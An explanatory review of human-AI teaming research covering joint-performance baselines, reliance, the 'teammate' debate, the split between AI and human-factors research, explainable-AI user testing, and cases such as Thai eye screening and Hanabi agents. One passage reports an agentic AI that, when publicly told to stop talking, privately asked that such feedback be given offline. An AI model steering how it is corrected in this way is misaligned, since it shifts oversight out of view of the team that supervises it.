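# Human-AI teams: why they need several disciplines, and how joint performance is measured and predicted

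## What is a human-AI team, and what is its joint performance?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. Examples include a radiologist who checks scans with a program that marks suspected tumours, and an aircrew in which software plans the route while one person flies and another photographs the ground. The team's joint performance is how well the people and the AI do the task together. Researchers study it in its own right because they can't predict it just from how well the people and the AI each do alone. For example, a skilled radiologist and an accurate program perform poorly together if the radiologist follows the program where it is wrong and overrules it where it is right.

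The definition comes from research on teams of people. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on AI in military operations, starts from the usual psychological account, in which a team has two or more members with a common goal, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence does the most to separate teams from other arrangements. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map, but neither is a member of a team. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. The report also distinguishes taskwork, the skills and procedures of the job itself, from teamwork, the knowledge and habits that let members coordinate. For the radiologist, reading the scan is taskwork, while knowing which tumours the program tends to miss, and looking for those first, is closer to teamwork.

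Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four grades of interdependence from the psychology of teams. In pooled work, each member contributes without interacting with the others. In sequential work, one member must finish before the next can start. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and in intensive work everyone interacts at once. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by these and other traits. The largest group, 18 studies, was sequential, with the AI offering an answer and the person making the final decision. The person could do the whole task unaided, and Hughes and Habli struggle to say how the AI in these studies is more than a tool. Current definitions require unique capabilities and an AI that people perceive as a teammate. Read strictly, they would exclude 25 of the studies analysed, or 46%.

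*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments to estimate joint performance. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in those experiments, a person decided after receiving input from the AI. The broad definition of a human-AI team includes this evidence, which a narrower one would exclude, but it also groups very different arrangements under one name.

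Five disciplines study parts of the subject:

- Computer science builds the AI. Its researchers design the algorithms and commonly judge them by how many test cases the system gets right by itself.
- Human factors, also called ergonomics, studies how people perform with machines, and designs machines and work to suit them.
- Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, remember, reason and decide, often by means of formal models.
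- Human-computer interaction designs and tests the ways people use computers. Sellen and Horvitz, in Communications of the ACM, set it beside human factors engineering, which took a largely separate path through safety-critical systems such as aircraft and industrial plants.
- Systems engineering is concerned with the assembled whole: which functions go to which part, people included, and whether the parts work once someone has put them together.

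### The joint cognitive system

In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating person and machine as one object of study. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of that paper, defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and so are some machines. Together, a person and a machine form another, the joint cognitive system, which is what the analyst should describe and the designer should design. The operator has a mental model, a working idea of how the machine behaves and when it fails, and the machine has assumptions about the operator built into it. Hollnagel and Woods make the designer responsible for ensuring that those assumptions match the actual users.

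*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) uses an example to show the difference between evaluating a machine alone and evaluating the human-machine pair. An expert system for diagnosis prompts the user for data and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Its builders call it a success if the solutions are usually correct. Within the pair, however, the user's job is to gather data and filter out the machine's mistakes, and Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. The user is also responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the solution. Woods saw a danger that users would come to reject everything or give up their own judgement. A user could instead solve each case independently and compare answers, but then both would be doing the same job, and it is an open question whether that redundancy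 works better than a pair whose members contribute different things.

Woods concluded that such a pair would probably not outperform the machine alone and might do worse. His test of an effective system was that the person and the machine together should do better than either could alone. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2024) applies the concept to current AI. It describes the person and the AI as two cognitive agents that share goals, control and situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), with the person holding final authority. The paper presents this as a framework for further exploration, with automated driving as the first application, and reports no measurements.

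### Three baselines

Woods's test requires three scores. Suppose there are 100 cases whose right answers we can establish afterwards. The human alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the two together get 82.

Against the human alone, the pair has gained 12 cases. This is augmentation. Against the AI alone, the better of the two members, it has gained 2, and this is synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the same thing in symbols. Let *X* be the truth about a case, *H* the human's judgement, *A* the AI's, and *F* the final decision. Augmentation of the human means

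Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*),

here 0.82 against 0.70. Synergy requires in addition that

Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*),

here 0.82 against 0.80. (In a real trial of 100 cases a margin of two could easily be luck.)

Many papers use "complementarity" where others use "synergy", and Campagner and his co-authors treat the words as equivalent. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a common version that counts losses instead of successes and requires the team's loss to be strictly lower than the smaller of the two individual losses. In the example, the pair makes 18 errors, fewer than the AI's 20 and the human's 30, so the condition holds. However, people also call two members complementary when they merely have different strengths, and such a pair can still fail to beat its better member.

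The relevant baseline depends on the alternative. Vaccaro and her co-authors note that augmentation is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a doctor must make the decision, using the AI alone, with its score of 80, is not an option, so the relevant measure is the gain of 12 over the doctor alone. But where the AI could do the job by itself, most people who speak of the promise of human-AI systems mean synergy, since otherwise one would use whichever of the two performs better alone.

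A study that leaves out the AI-alone baseline can report a success even when the team did worse than the AI would have done alone. Suppose the human alone got 70 cases right, the AI alone 80, and the pair 76. A study that measured only the human alone would correctly report an improvement of 6 cases, but handing everything to the AI would have got 4 more right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) identified this problem in research on AI systems that explain their predictions. Many studies had reported that explanations improve team performance, but all of them used an AI significantly more accurate than both the human partner and the team. The baseline is still often missing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised comparisons of one condition with another) from experiments with generative AI. Only 171 came with a measurement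 of the AI working alone, so it is impossible to tell whether there was synergy in more than nine in ten.

For some teams, solo baselines do not exist. A pilot cannot fly, navigate and photograph at once, and in several of the game experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, each member controls actions that the other cannot perform. Vaccaro and her co-authors had to exclude such tasks from their 2024 analysis because it required a score for each member alone. The three-baseline comparison therefore works best for the assistant arrangement, which has the weakest claim to be a team, and cannot be used where members depend on each other most.

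### Reliance

When a person makes the final decision, the AI's output affects the result only as far as the person acts on it. Reliance is how far the final decision follows that output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish this behaviour, which researchers can observe, from trust, an attitude they usually ask about. Someone who has little trust in a system may still rely on it because they have to use it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts inappropriately delegating a decision to an AI system as over-reliance. This is useful for AI agents, which may carry out a task without offering advice for a person to accept or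 reject.

When a person's own judgment matches the AI's recommendation, we can't tell which one the person followed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own judgment.

A person can rely heavily on an AI without relying on it well. In the running example, a person who always adopted the AI's answer would score 80 without ever distinguishing right advice from wrong. The augmentation would be 10 cases and the synergy would be zero. To reach 82, the team must have corrected the AI's errors in two more cases than it changed the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

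### The dispute over "teammate"

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. The best-known opponent is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) asked the field to drop the imagery of intelligent autonomous teammates and speak of powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices. He later called these "supertools" and "tele-bots". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* defines supertools as powerful automation that enhances what users can do, and tele-bots as mobile, dexterous machinery for working at a distance. Shneiderman objects that designers who aim at a teammate will imitate a person when they could build something more useful. He also objects that users who hear the word "teammate" will expect abilities and intentions that the system lacks, and asks whether they "will be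 misled, deceived, and disappointed".

The National Academies committee granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word "team". In its view, team members need not have equal abilities, responsibility or authority, and they need not all be human. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and after a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones had their own roles in the response without searching as a person would. The committee kept the word mainly because it draws attention to coordination and mutual back-up, and the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and saw this as a reason to spell out the criteria.

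Both sides want the human in charge, so they disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The remaining question, how the word affects the people who build and use these systems, is largely empirical, and neither side offered much data on it. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems professionally, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick".

In a more recent study, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) examined an AI agent that worked unprompted in the chats and documents of over 20 teams at a large technology company, and interviewed 17 of its users. The users disagreed about what it was. One said that teammates are human and the agent is not, while another team gave it a name and female pronouns. When an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking, it sent a private message asking for such feedback to be given offline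 in future, and an impressed user concluded, "It has a feeling." This is the kind of misreading Shneiderman warned of. Yet many of the failures that wasted people's time were failures of coordination. The agent treated outdated notes as current, and it tagged a vice president in 16 separate software bugs. A designer who thought of the agent only as a tool might not have looked for those problems, which is the committee's point. The study cannot settle the matter, because the developers had also instructed the agent to be friendly and social, and nobody can separate the effect of that persona from the effect of the word "teammate".

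The answer does affect how researchers study the process of working together. If a program labels an image and a person accepts or rejects the label, researchers would naturally measure the person's reliance on the program, and it would be odd to ask whether the program anticipates the person's needs. That question makes sense for the aircrew, as do questions about who tells whom what and when, and whether the members understand the situation in the same way. Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one such case do not automatically apply to another. For example, a lesson about shared leadership from a football-like video game has little bearing on an image classifier whose user makes every decision.

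Calling the AI a "teammate" or a "supertool" does not in itself change the outcome scores. The human alone still gets 70 cases right, the AI alone 80 and the two together 82. If the label leads people to rely more on the AI, the joint score, counted the same way, may rise or fall.

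## How far apart are AI research and human-factors research?

Computer scientists build the AI in a human-AI team, but most of the research on how users perform with it comes from human factors and psychology. Since the 1960s these groups have had different aims, funders, methods and places to publish. The gap is easiest to measure in explainable AI, which tries to make a system's behaviour understandable to people. An explanation works only if someone understands it, so one can check whether the researchers tested it on people. In each of four reviews, most papers had no such test. It is harder to establish whether the two groups read and cite each other.

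### How the fields came apart

The idea of designing a person and a computer as a pair is older than the split between AI and human-factors research. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms that depend closely on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Licklider, a psychologist, wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions. The eight-page article appeared in a human-factors journal, the IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics, but much of it concerns computer memory, programming languages and time-sharing, which lets many users share one machine.

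Licklider's evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, and he conceded that a sample of one was inadequate. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, and no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Converting the data took hours, after which he could read off the answer in seconds.

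Licklider meant symbiosis to differ from the large control systems of the time, which engineers had tried to automate fully, leaving operators the jobs they could not automate. He also expected symbiosis to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500."

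Many early AI researchers expected machines to match human intelligence soon. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. On that timetable there was little reason to study screen layouts or command names, because intelligent machines would soon solve such problems themselves. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a social history of AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) by an HCI researcher who had worked in several AI groups, notes the irony that Licklider, a psychologist who doubted this timetable, did so much to fund AI research. In 1962 he became head of the office that funded computing research at ARPA, the US defence research agency. Project MAC at MIT received $14 million for 1963 and over $20 million a year by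 the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars.

The fields also disagreed about what intelligence is and how to study it. Most of AI's founders began as mathematicians, and they favoured theorem proving and board games, where a few exact rules apply to a small set of objects. John McCarthy, who wrote the 1956 workshop announcement in which the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared, recalled that the aim was to get away from studying human behaviour, and that AI began "as a branch of computer science and not as a branch of psychology". HCI came out of psychology, and its researchers held that nobody can design a complex interaction from formal rules alone, so designers must try an interface out on people, preferably early and often. AI researchers could do respectable work without such user tests, which were a basic step in HCI.

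Changes in funding pushed the two fields further apart. In the mid-1970s, after a harshly critical British government report and the end of a large American programme on speech understanding, AI funding shrank and HCI grew. AI funding recovered in the 1980s, reaching $400 million in 1988 for one American defence programme alone. AI researchers proclaimed that people would soon talk to computers, which made work on other kinds of interface look pointless. MCC, an American research consortium, turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. Then AI funding collapsed again. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from a peak of 4,000 to 5,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, while computer science departments hired HCI staff.

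Grudin interprets this alternation as rivalry. Some of it may be coincidence, but he also has more direct evidence. In the early 1990s, much of the National Science Foundation's budget for human interaction went to AI topics, and a programme manager told Grudin he was proudest of having doubled the money for natural language understanding.

Grudin's history mainly concerns the HCI of the CHI conference, the field's best-known meeting. For a time, human factors was probably closer to AI than CHI was. CHI researchers studied people who choose to use a product, typically by watching a small group of new users and looking for large problems. Human-factors researchers studied people whose jobs require them to use a product. They typically trained the participants and ran a controlled experiment, looking for small but statistically significant effects. Most AI products of the 1980s, such as speech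 systems for the military, were ones people had to use for their jobs, and the American and British governments paid for considerable human-factors research on them. Human-factors researchers were prominent at the first Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 1993, but when the conference resumed in 1997 it had moved away from them and towards AI.

Woods's criticism of expert systems shows how the split looked from the human-factors side. Woods observed that developers treated a program's accuracy and its acceptance by users as separate matters. If doctors ignored a program's advice, developers looked for a remedy outside its reasoning. They proposed bundling the program with useful record-keeping functions, or letting doctors enter the facts they thought important even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought the doctors' reluctance was probably a symptom of a badly designed pairing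 of person and machine. He also quoted an account of a program that lays out computer chips without involving the engineer, but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer must then rethink the problem from the beginning, because he doesn't know why the program put anything where it did.

Woods published this in AI Magazine, so it did reach AI readers. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, by Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), appeared in the International Journal of Man-Machine Studies. Grudin names that journal as one of the places where AI and HCI researchers met, and says that little of the research from such places reached either field's main conferences and journals. The journal concentrated on AI after 1985. A separate journal, Knowledge Acquisition, split off from it in 1989 and merged back into it in 1996.

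By 2009 Grudin thought the separation was ending. Ordinary PCs could run AI techniques, HCI researchers were adopting them, and he considered greater interaction between the fields "all but inevitable". In the same issue of AI Magazine, Lieberman (2009) wrote that people in HCI still thought AI unreliable and people in AI still thought interfaces merely cosmetic. He considered both views unjustified prejudices that hindered interaction between the fields.

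### The diagnosis in the 2020s

Thirteen years later, the National Academies committee was still asking for better ways to get human-factors engineers, systems engineers and computer scientists into the same development team. The committee was advising on AI for military command and control. Its 57 research objectives cover how to model and measure human-AI teams, how the members should communicate and divide control, what people need to know about the AI and when, how trust and bias develop, and how to train people and test systems. The committee sorted them by whether researchers might meet them within 1 to 5 years (by 2027), 6 to 10 years, or 10 to 15 years.

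The committee judged that a human-AI team will be more effective than either member alone only if the people can do four things: understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Computer scientists have to help meet all four requirements. For example, whether users can predict a system depends partly on how its engineers trained it and what they let users see. A human-factors researcher can find out that users fail to predict the system, but usually cannot rebuild it.

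The report's description of AI is out of date. The committee described AI as brittle, limited in perception, prone to hidden biases and lacking a model of cause and effect. It did not expect AI to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations without help any time soon. AI systems now do many long and unfamiliar tasks by themselves, which weakens the committee's argument that people must stay involved because AI cannot manage alone.

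Its other main argument, which is about people, has held up better. Some thirty years of research had found that people struggle to monitor complex automation. They misunderstand what it is doing, lose track of the situation, let its output bias their decisions, and lose the manual skills they need when they have to step in. The committee expected such problems to continue "even with more capable AI-based automation". More capable AI may well make some of them worse. Woods had already asked how users would keep the expertise to catch a machine's mistakes once the machine did the work. If more capable AI makes fewer mistakes, users will get even less practice at catching them.

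Xu and Gao write that the human-factors community leads current work on human-AI teaming and that this work concentrates on the human side. They want computer scientists to get involved, for instance by helping to build models that predict joint performance in numbers. According to the US government's 2023 plan for AI research, which they also cite, programmes focused on how well AI performs independently generally neglect what it must do within a team. Their article is a short magazine piece and gives no count of who does the research. They rely on the National Academies report for the claim that the human-factors community leads.

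Xu and Gao's framework for human-AI teams is an attempt to join the disciplines. It combines Hollnagel and Woods's joint cognitive system, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, and the concept of an agent from computer science. The framework gives the AI the same three stages of situation awareness as the person, from perceiving to predicting, and connects the two through an interface. Both disciplines can therefore work from one diagram, but the symmetry is an assumption. A designer can give an AI these stages on paper without knowing whether a trained system processes information in anything like that way.

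Xu and Gao use automated driving as an example of work in "silos". The standard classification of automated vehicles has six levels. Xu and Gao object that these levels emphasise what the vehicle can do and assign each function to either the driver or the car. The driver ends up supervising a machine for long periods, a role Xu and Gao consider unsustainable. Under their framework, designers would instead ask how the driver and car can share awareness of the road, and how control should pass between them as conditions change. The contrast is plausible, but Xu and Gao could not yet show that vehicles designed this way are safer.

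### How many explanations have researchers tested on people?

Counting the papers that report tests on people gives a firmer measure of the gap. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such count. The team worked with a professional librarian for three months to refine searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. A first search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" found 18,254 papers from about a decade. A second search narrowed these to 253 papers that also contained a word for a person ("human", "user", "end-user") closely followed by a word for a test ("experiment", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback", "interview" and a few others).

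Three people scored each of these papers on whether it reported testing the explanation method on humans. They set aside 16 as off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 included some kind of study with people. Suh and colleagues calculated that those 128 were 0.7% of the original 18,254. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh had expected 40% or, pessimistically, 30%.

The 109 papers without a test had nonetheless mentioned people in their abstracts. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Others only trained the system on data from people or compared its output with labels that people had supplied. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal whose sender can't know that it arrived until someone confirms having received and understood it.

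The figure of 0.7% is probably too low, because the team counted the 18,001 papers that the second search removed as containing no test, without reading them. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required particular pairs of words in a particular order. An abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" contains none of those pairs, even though "user study" is a common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues' data also can't support their statement that, among papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 in 1,000 provide such evidence.

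The denominator is uncertain too, because some papers on explainable AI are not meant to help users. For example, scientists may use an explanation to find out which physical principle a model has picked up, and an expert can check that principle directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but think it covers a small minority of the work. They also found that about 6% of the 253 papers were off-topic, and removing the same share from the total still gave roughly 0.7%. However, the off-topic rate may well be higher among papers that had not been filtered by a search for user tests.

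Suh and colleagues' main reply is that even if the true number of papers with user studies were ten times higher, the share would still be only 7%. Another collection suggests that the undercount is less than tenfold. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. This comparison is rough because the two collections may cover different papers, and there may be more user studies than Pičulin and colleagues analysed. The number found also depends on the search. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, identified 97 core papers with human evaluations over five years.

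Smaller reviews avoid the problem with keywords because the reviewers can read every paper. Suh and colleagues summarise three such reviews. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg examined the papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Wells and Bednarz reviewed work on explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from leading AI conferences.

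| Review | Papers examined | Papers with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2017) | 23 | none |
| Wells and Bednarz (2021) | 25 | 8 |
| Nauta and colleagues (2023) | 300 | about 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues (2025) | 18,254 | 128 (0.7%) |

One in five is the more believable figure for papers at leading AI conferences. The 0.7% is better read as the share that a strict keyword search could confirm across a very mixed literature. Nauta and colleagues also found that one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, typically a few convincing-looking examples.

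A division of labour, in which a computer scientist invents a method and somebody else tests it later, is a weak defence of the untested papers because the later tests are generally not good. These reviews can't rule out such a division, since they counted papers rather than methods. A single popular method might appear untested in hundreds of papers and well tested in a few others.

Most of the user studies that Pičulin and colleagues analysed had serious faults: they could not be reproduced, or they lacked a discussion of limitations, a baseline or a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no useful information about the model. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether people benefited from the content of an explanation or merely from being shown one. The participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and real work. Pičulin and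 colleagues partly blame "functional" evaluation, which scores an explanation by properties that a computer can calculate without involving people.

Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of pilots, doctors or security experts, and some tested only two or three experts. Many studies only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. A favourable answer to either question does not show that anyone made a better decision.

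Testing AI with people is difficult because people are biased and a representative group of experts is hard to assemble. Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets AI researchers use to test accuracy are also biased, imperfectly matched to their use and slow to build, and that researchers use them anyway. That seems right, though it supports imperfect tests on people in general more than the particular tests researchers have been running.

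It is unclear how much of the lack of testing comes from a gap between disciplines. Human-factors researchers could plausibly have helped, since controlled experiments with trained participants are standard practice in their field. But when Suh and colleagues presented their results at the CHI conference, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security reported the same problem in their own fields. A researcher in disability studies described developers who test a tool for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds. The team also left open whether papers with tests tend to appear at human-centred conferences such as CHI rather than AI conferences such as NeurIPS, which would connect testing to disciplines more directly.

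### Do the fields cite each other?

Citations can show whether researchers in one field read work from the other. In 2017, Miller and colleagues found that 4 of the 23 workshop papers they examined cited relevant social science, and only 1 built a model on it. Their paper urged AI researchers to draw on the social and behavioural sciences, but Suh and colleagues found that only 11 of the 253 papers they examined cited it. Six of those 11 included a test on people, about the same rate as in the rest of the set. Eleven papers are too few to conclude much, but they give no sign that papers citing the advice were more likely to follow it. Citations of the paper have increased, from roughly 15 new ones in 2018–2019 to 100 in 2023–2024.

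Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, mapped a much larger body of work. They searched two databases for publications since 2021 on people and AI working together in the workplace, screened 1,523 and kept 364. They then linked any two papers that cited the same source, a method known as bibliographic coupling, and dropped papers that had no links or lacked usable reference data. The network had 299 papers and 2,607 links, about 6% of all possible pairs. A clustering program divided nearly all the papers into five groups of 54 to 75.

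The groups in the network followed topics rather than disciplines: human variables such as trust, types of task, explanations, robots, and how people react to good or bad AI performance. Berretta and her co-authors, most of them work psychologists, had hoped to use the groups to compare disciplinary perspectives. If computer scientists and human-factors researchers worked from entirely separate literatures, the groups would probably have followed disciplines. The groups also overlapped a good deal. The network's modularity, a standard score that compares the share of links inside groups with the share expected by chance, was 0.36. Zero means no better than chance, and real networks commonly score from 0.3 to 0.7.

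That result is some evidence against a complete split, but only within a small area. The search included only papers about people and AI working together, so it left out the great majority of AI research, where the neglect of users would be greatest. A link also doesn't mean that anyone read work from another field, because a roboticist and a psychologist who cite the same paper on trust are linked even if neither has heard of the other.

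Berretta and colleagues then read the 45 most central papers, four of them only in abstract. They found that the technical perspective dominated almost everywhere and that most of the researchers came from computer science and engineering. This appears to contradict Xu and Gao, who say that human factors leads. Vocabulary may explain much of the difference. The group that Berretta and colleagues label human-oriented, whose central papers came mostly from ergonomics and psychology journals, tended to use the word "teaming". None of the central papers on robots used that word for people and robots working together; they used "interaction" or "collaboration". A search for "human-AI teaming" will therefore turn up human-factors research first, and adding "collaboration", "cooperation" and "symbiosis" brings in the engineering research.

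Different vocabularies make it harder for researchers to find each other's work, and even when they use the same word, they may mean different things by it. Among the 13 papers with the strongest links across the whole network, Berretta and colleagues found only four whose authors tried to define the kind of teamwork they were studying. The papers on explanations presented collaboration as a necessary step back from full automation because of legal, ethical or safety concerns. But authors in the group on AI performance mostly saw autonomous teammates as the goal that technology was advancing towards.

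Two disciplines may also be too few. In their editorial *Human-centered AI at work*, Kluge, Wilkens and colleagues (2024) list about a dozen that study the subject, from machine learning and robotics to sociology, law and labour relations, and these define human-centred AI differently. They repeat the finding that engineering perspectives dominate, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Kluge and a co-author had also worked on the review by Berretta and colleagues.

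A more recent review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), covers work up to August 2025. It includes 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming with human participants, selected from 957 records. The largest category, 22%, dealt with teamwork in general rather than any one industry. Another 19% used games, 12% concerned aviation and defence, 11% emergency response and 9% healthcare. The main topic was performance in 24 studies, trust in 15, explanations in 13, and team processes such as coordination and shared understanding in 10.

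Kargarnovin and colleagues describe earlier reviews as fragmented along disciplinary, conceptual or application boundaries. Their own map of the field has four clusters, two of which resemble the old division. One centres on HCI, with terms such as user interfaces, team working and healthcare. Another centres on decision-making and machine learning, and includes multi-agent systems and autonomous agents. Of the other two, one centres on AI in general, along with trust and collaboration, and the other on management and information systems. The map shows which keywords occur together in the same records, but not who cites whom. The review also included only studies with human participants, so we can't use its 104 studies to estimate how often AI researchers leave people out.

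The gap in citations is less well measured than the gap in testing. Neither Berretta and colleagues nor Kargarnovin and colleagues counted how often papers at AI conferences cite human-factors journals, or the reverse. Such a count would need the reference lists from, for example, a year of NeurIPS papers and a year of the journal Human Factors. It would also have to adjust for the size of each field, because AI researchers publish far more and would be cited more often even if nobody favoured their own field.

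## What does each discipline contribute that the others miss?

A discipline working alone can miss what it needs to know about a human-AI team. In several well-documented projects, capable researchers measured the part of the team that their own field knows how to measure, but the problem was in another part.

### An accurate eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients to screen and only about 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google built a deep-learning system that could, in principle, read a picture in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.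 *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used an eye-screening system. They visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures,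 and resented referrals for eyes that looked healthy to them. The images also had to be sent to a remote server for processing, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

The threshold makes sense if the aim is accuracy. Suppose a system correctly grades 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20 of every 100 that nurses take. It gives correct answers for 76 of the 100 (95% of 80), yet its accuracy on a test of gradable images would still be 95%. A lower threshold would mean fewer rejections and probably more errors. The best setting depends on how a rejection affects patients, which a computer scientist can't learn from a set of retinal images. Some of these patients lost a day's work and had to make a long journey because of one.

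The National Academies committee cited the case as a failure to study the context of use: who the users are, what they do, how people and machines divide the work, and what situations can arise. Human-factors researchers learn this by observing and interviewing people at work. But the committee went too far in writing that the system "proved unusable" in the clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This was apparently the trial that Beede's field work accompanied. The system detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening retinopathy, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked its readings, and was as good as they were at identifying patients without the condition. The model was therefore accurate in real clinics too,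 and the trouble came from the lighting, the internet connections and the rule for handling a rejected image.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a remedy that changed the referral protocol but not the model. The team had been referring every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. Under the new protocol, eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's records, which saved some patients an unnecessary trip.

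### A card-playing partner that people disliked

A nurse who screens eyes has little need to work out how the AI reaches its output, but partners in the card game Hanabi constantly have to guess what the other is thinking. In the two-player version, the players try to build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. Each sees the other's cards but not their own, and they can share information about the cards only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. A good player therefore has to work out why a partner gave a particular hint.

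AI researchers usually score a Hanabi program by how well it plays with a copy of itself or with programs it did not meet in training. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the published average scores. Few of the programs had also played with people. Three that learned by reinforcement learning show how much the partner matters:

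| Program | With a copy of itself | With other programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Test conditions varied between studies, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 24 to 9 is large. Programs that train with copies of themselves can develop private conventions, and a partner who doesn't know them will misread the hints.

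Other-Play's training is designed to avoid private conventions. Siu and colleagues compared it with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules and uses common human conventions. They expected people to score better with Other-Play and to like it more. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players favoured SmartBot on seven of eight direct comparisons, including trust, reliability and how well they understood it. They were split on the eighth, mental workload. One player scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot.

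The 19 more experienced players judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest an explanation from psychology, Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. In this model, experts facing uncertainty typically decide with much less effort by recognising a familiar type of situation and using what they know about it. That knowledge helps little when a partner's moves fit no familiar type. The scores support this explanation only weakly. More experienced players scored higher in SmartBot games (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation in Other-Play games (0.19) was not statistically significant, but it is too close to the SmartBot figure to establish a difference.

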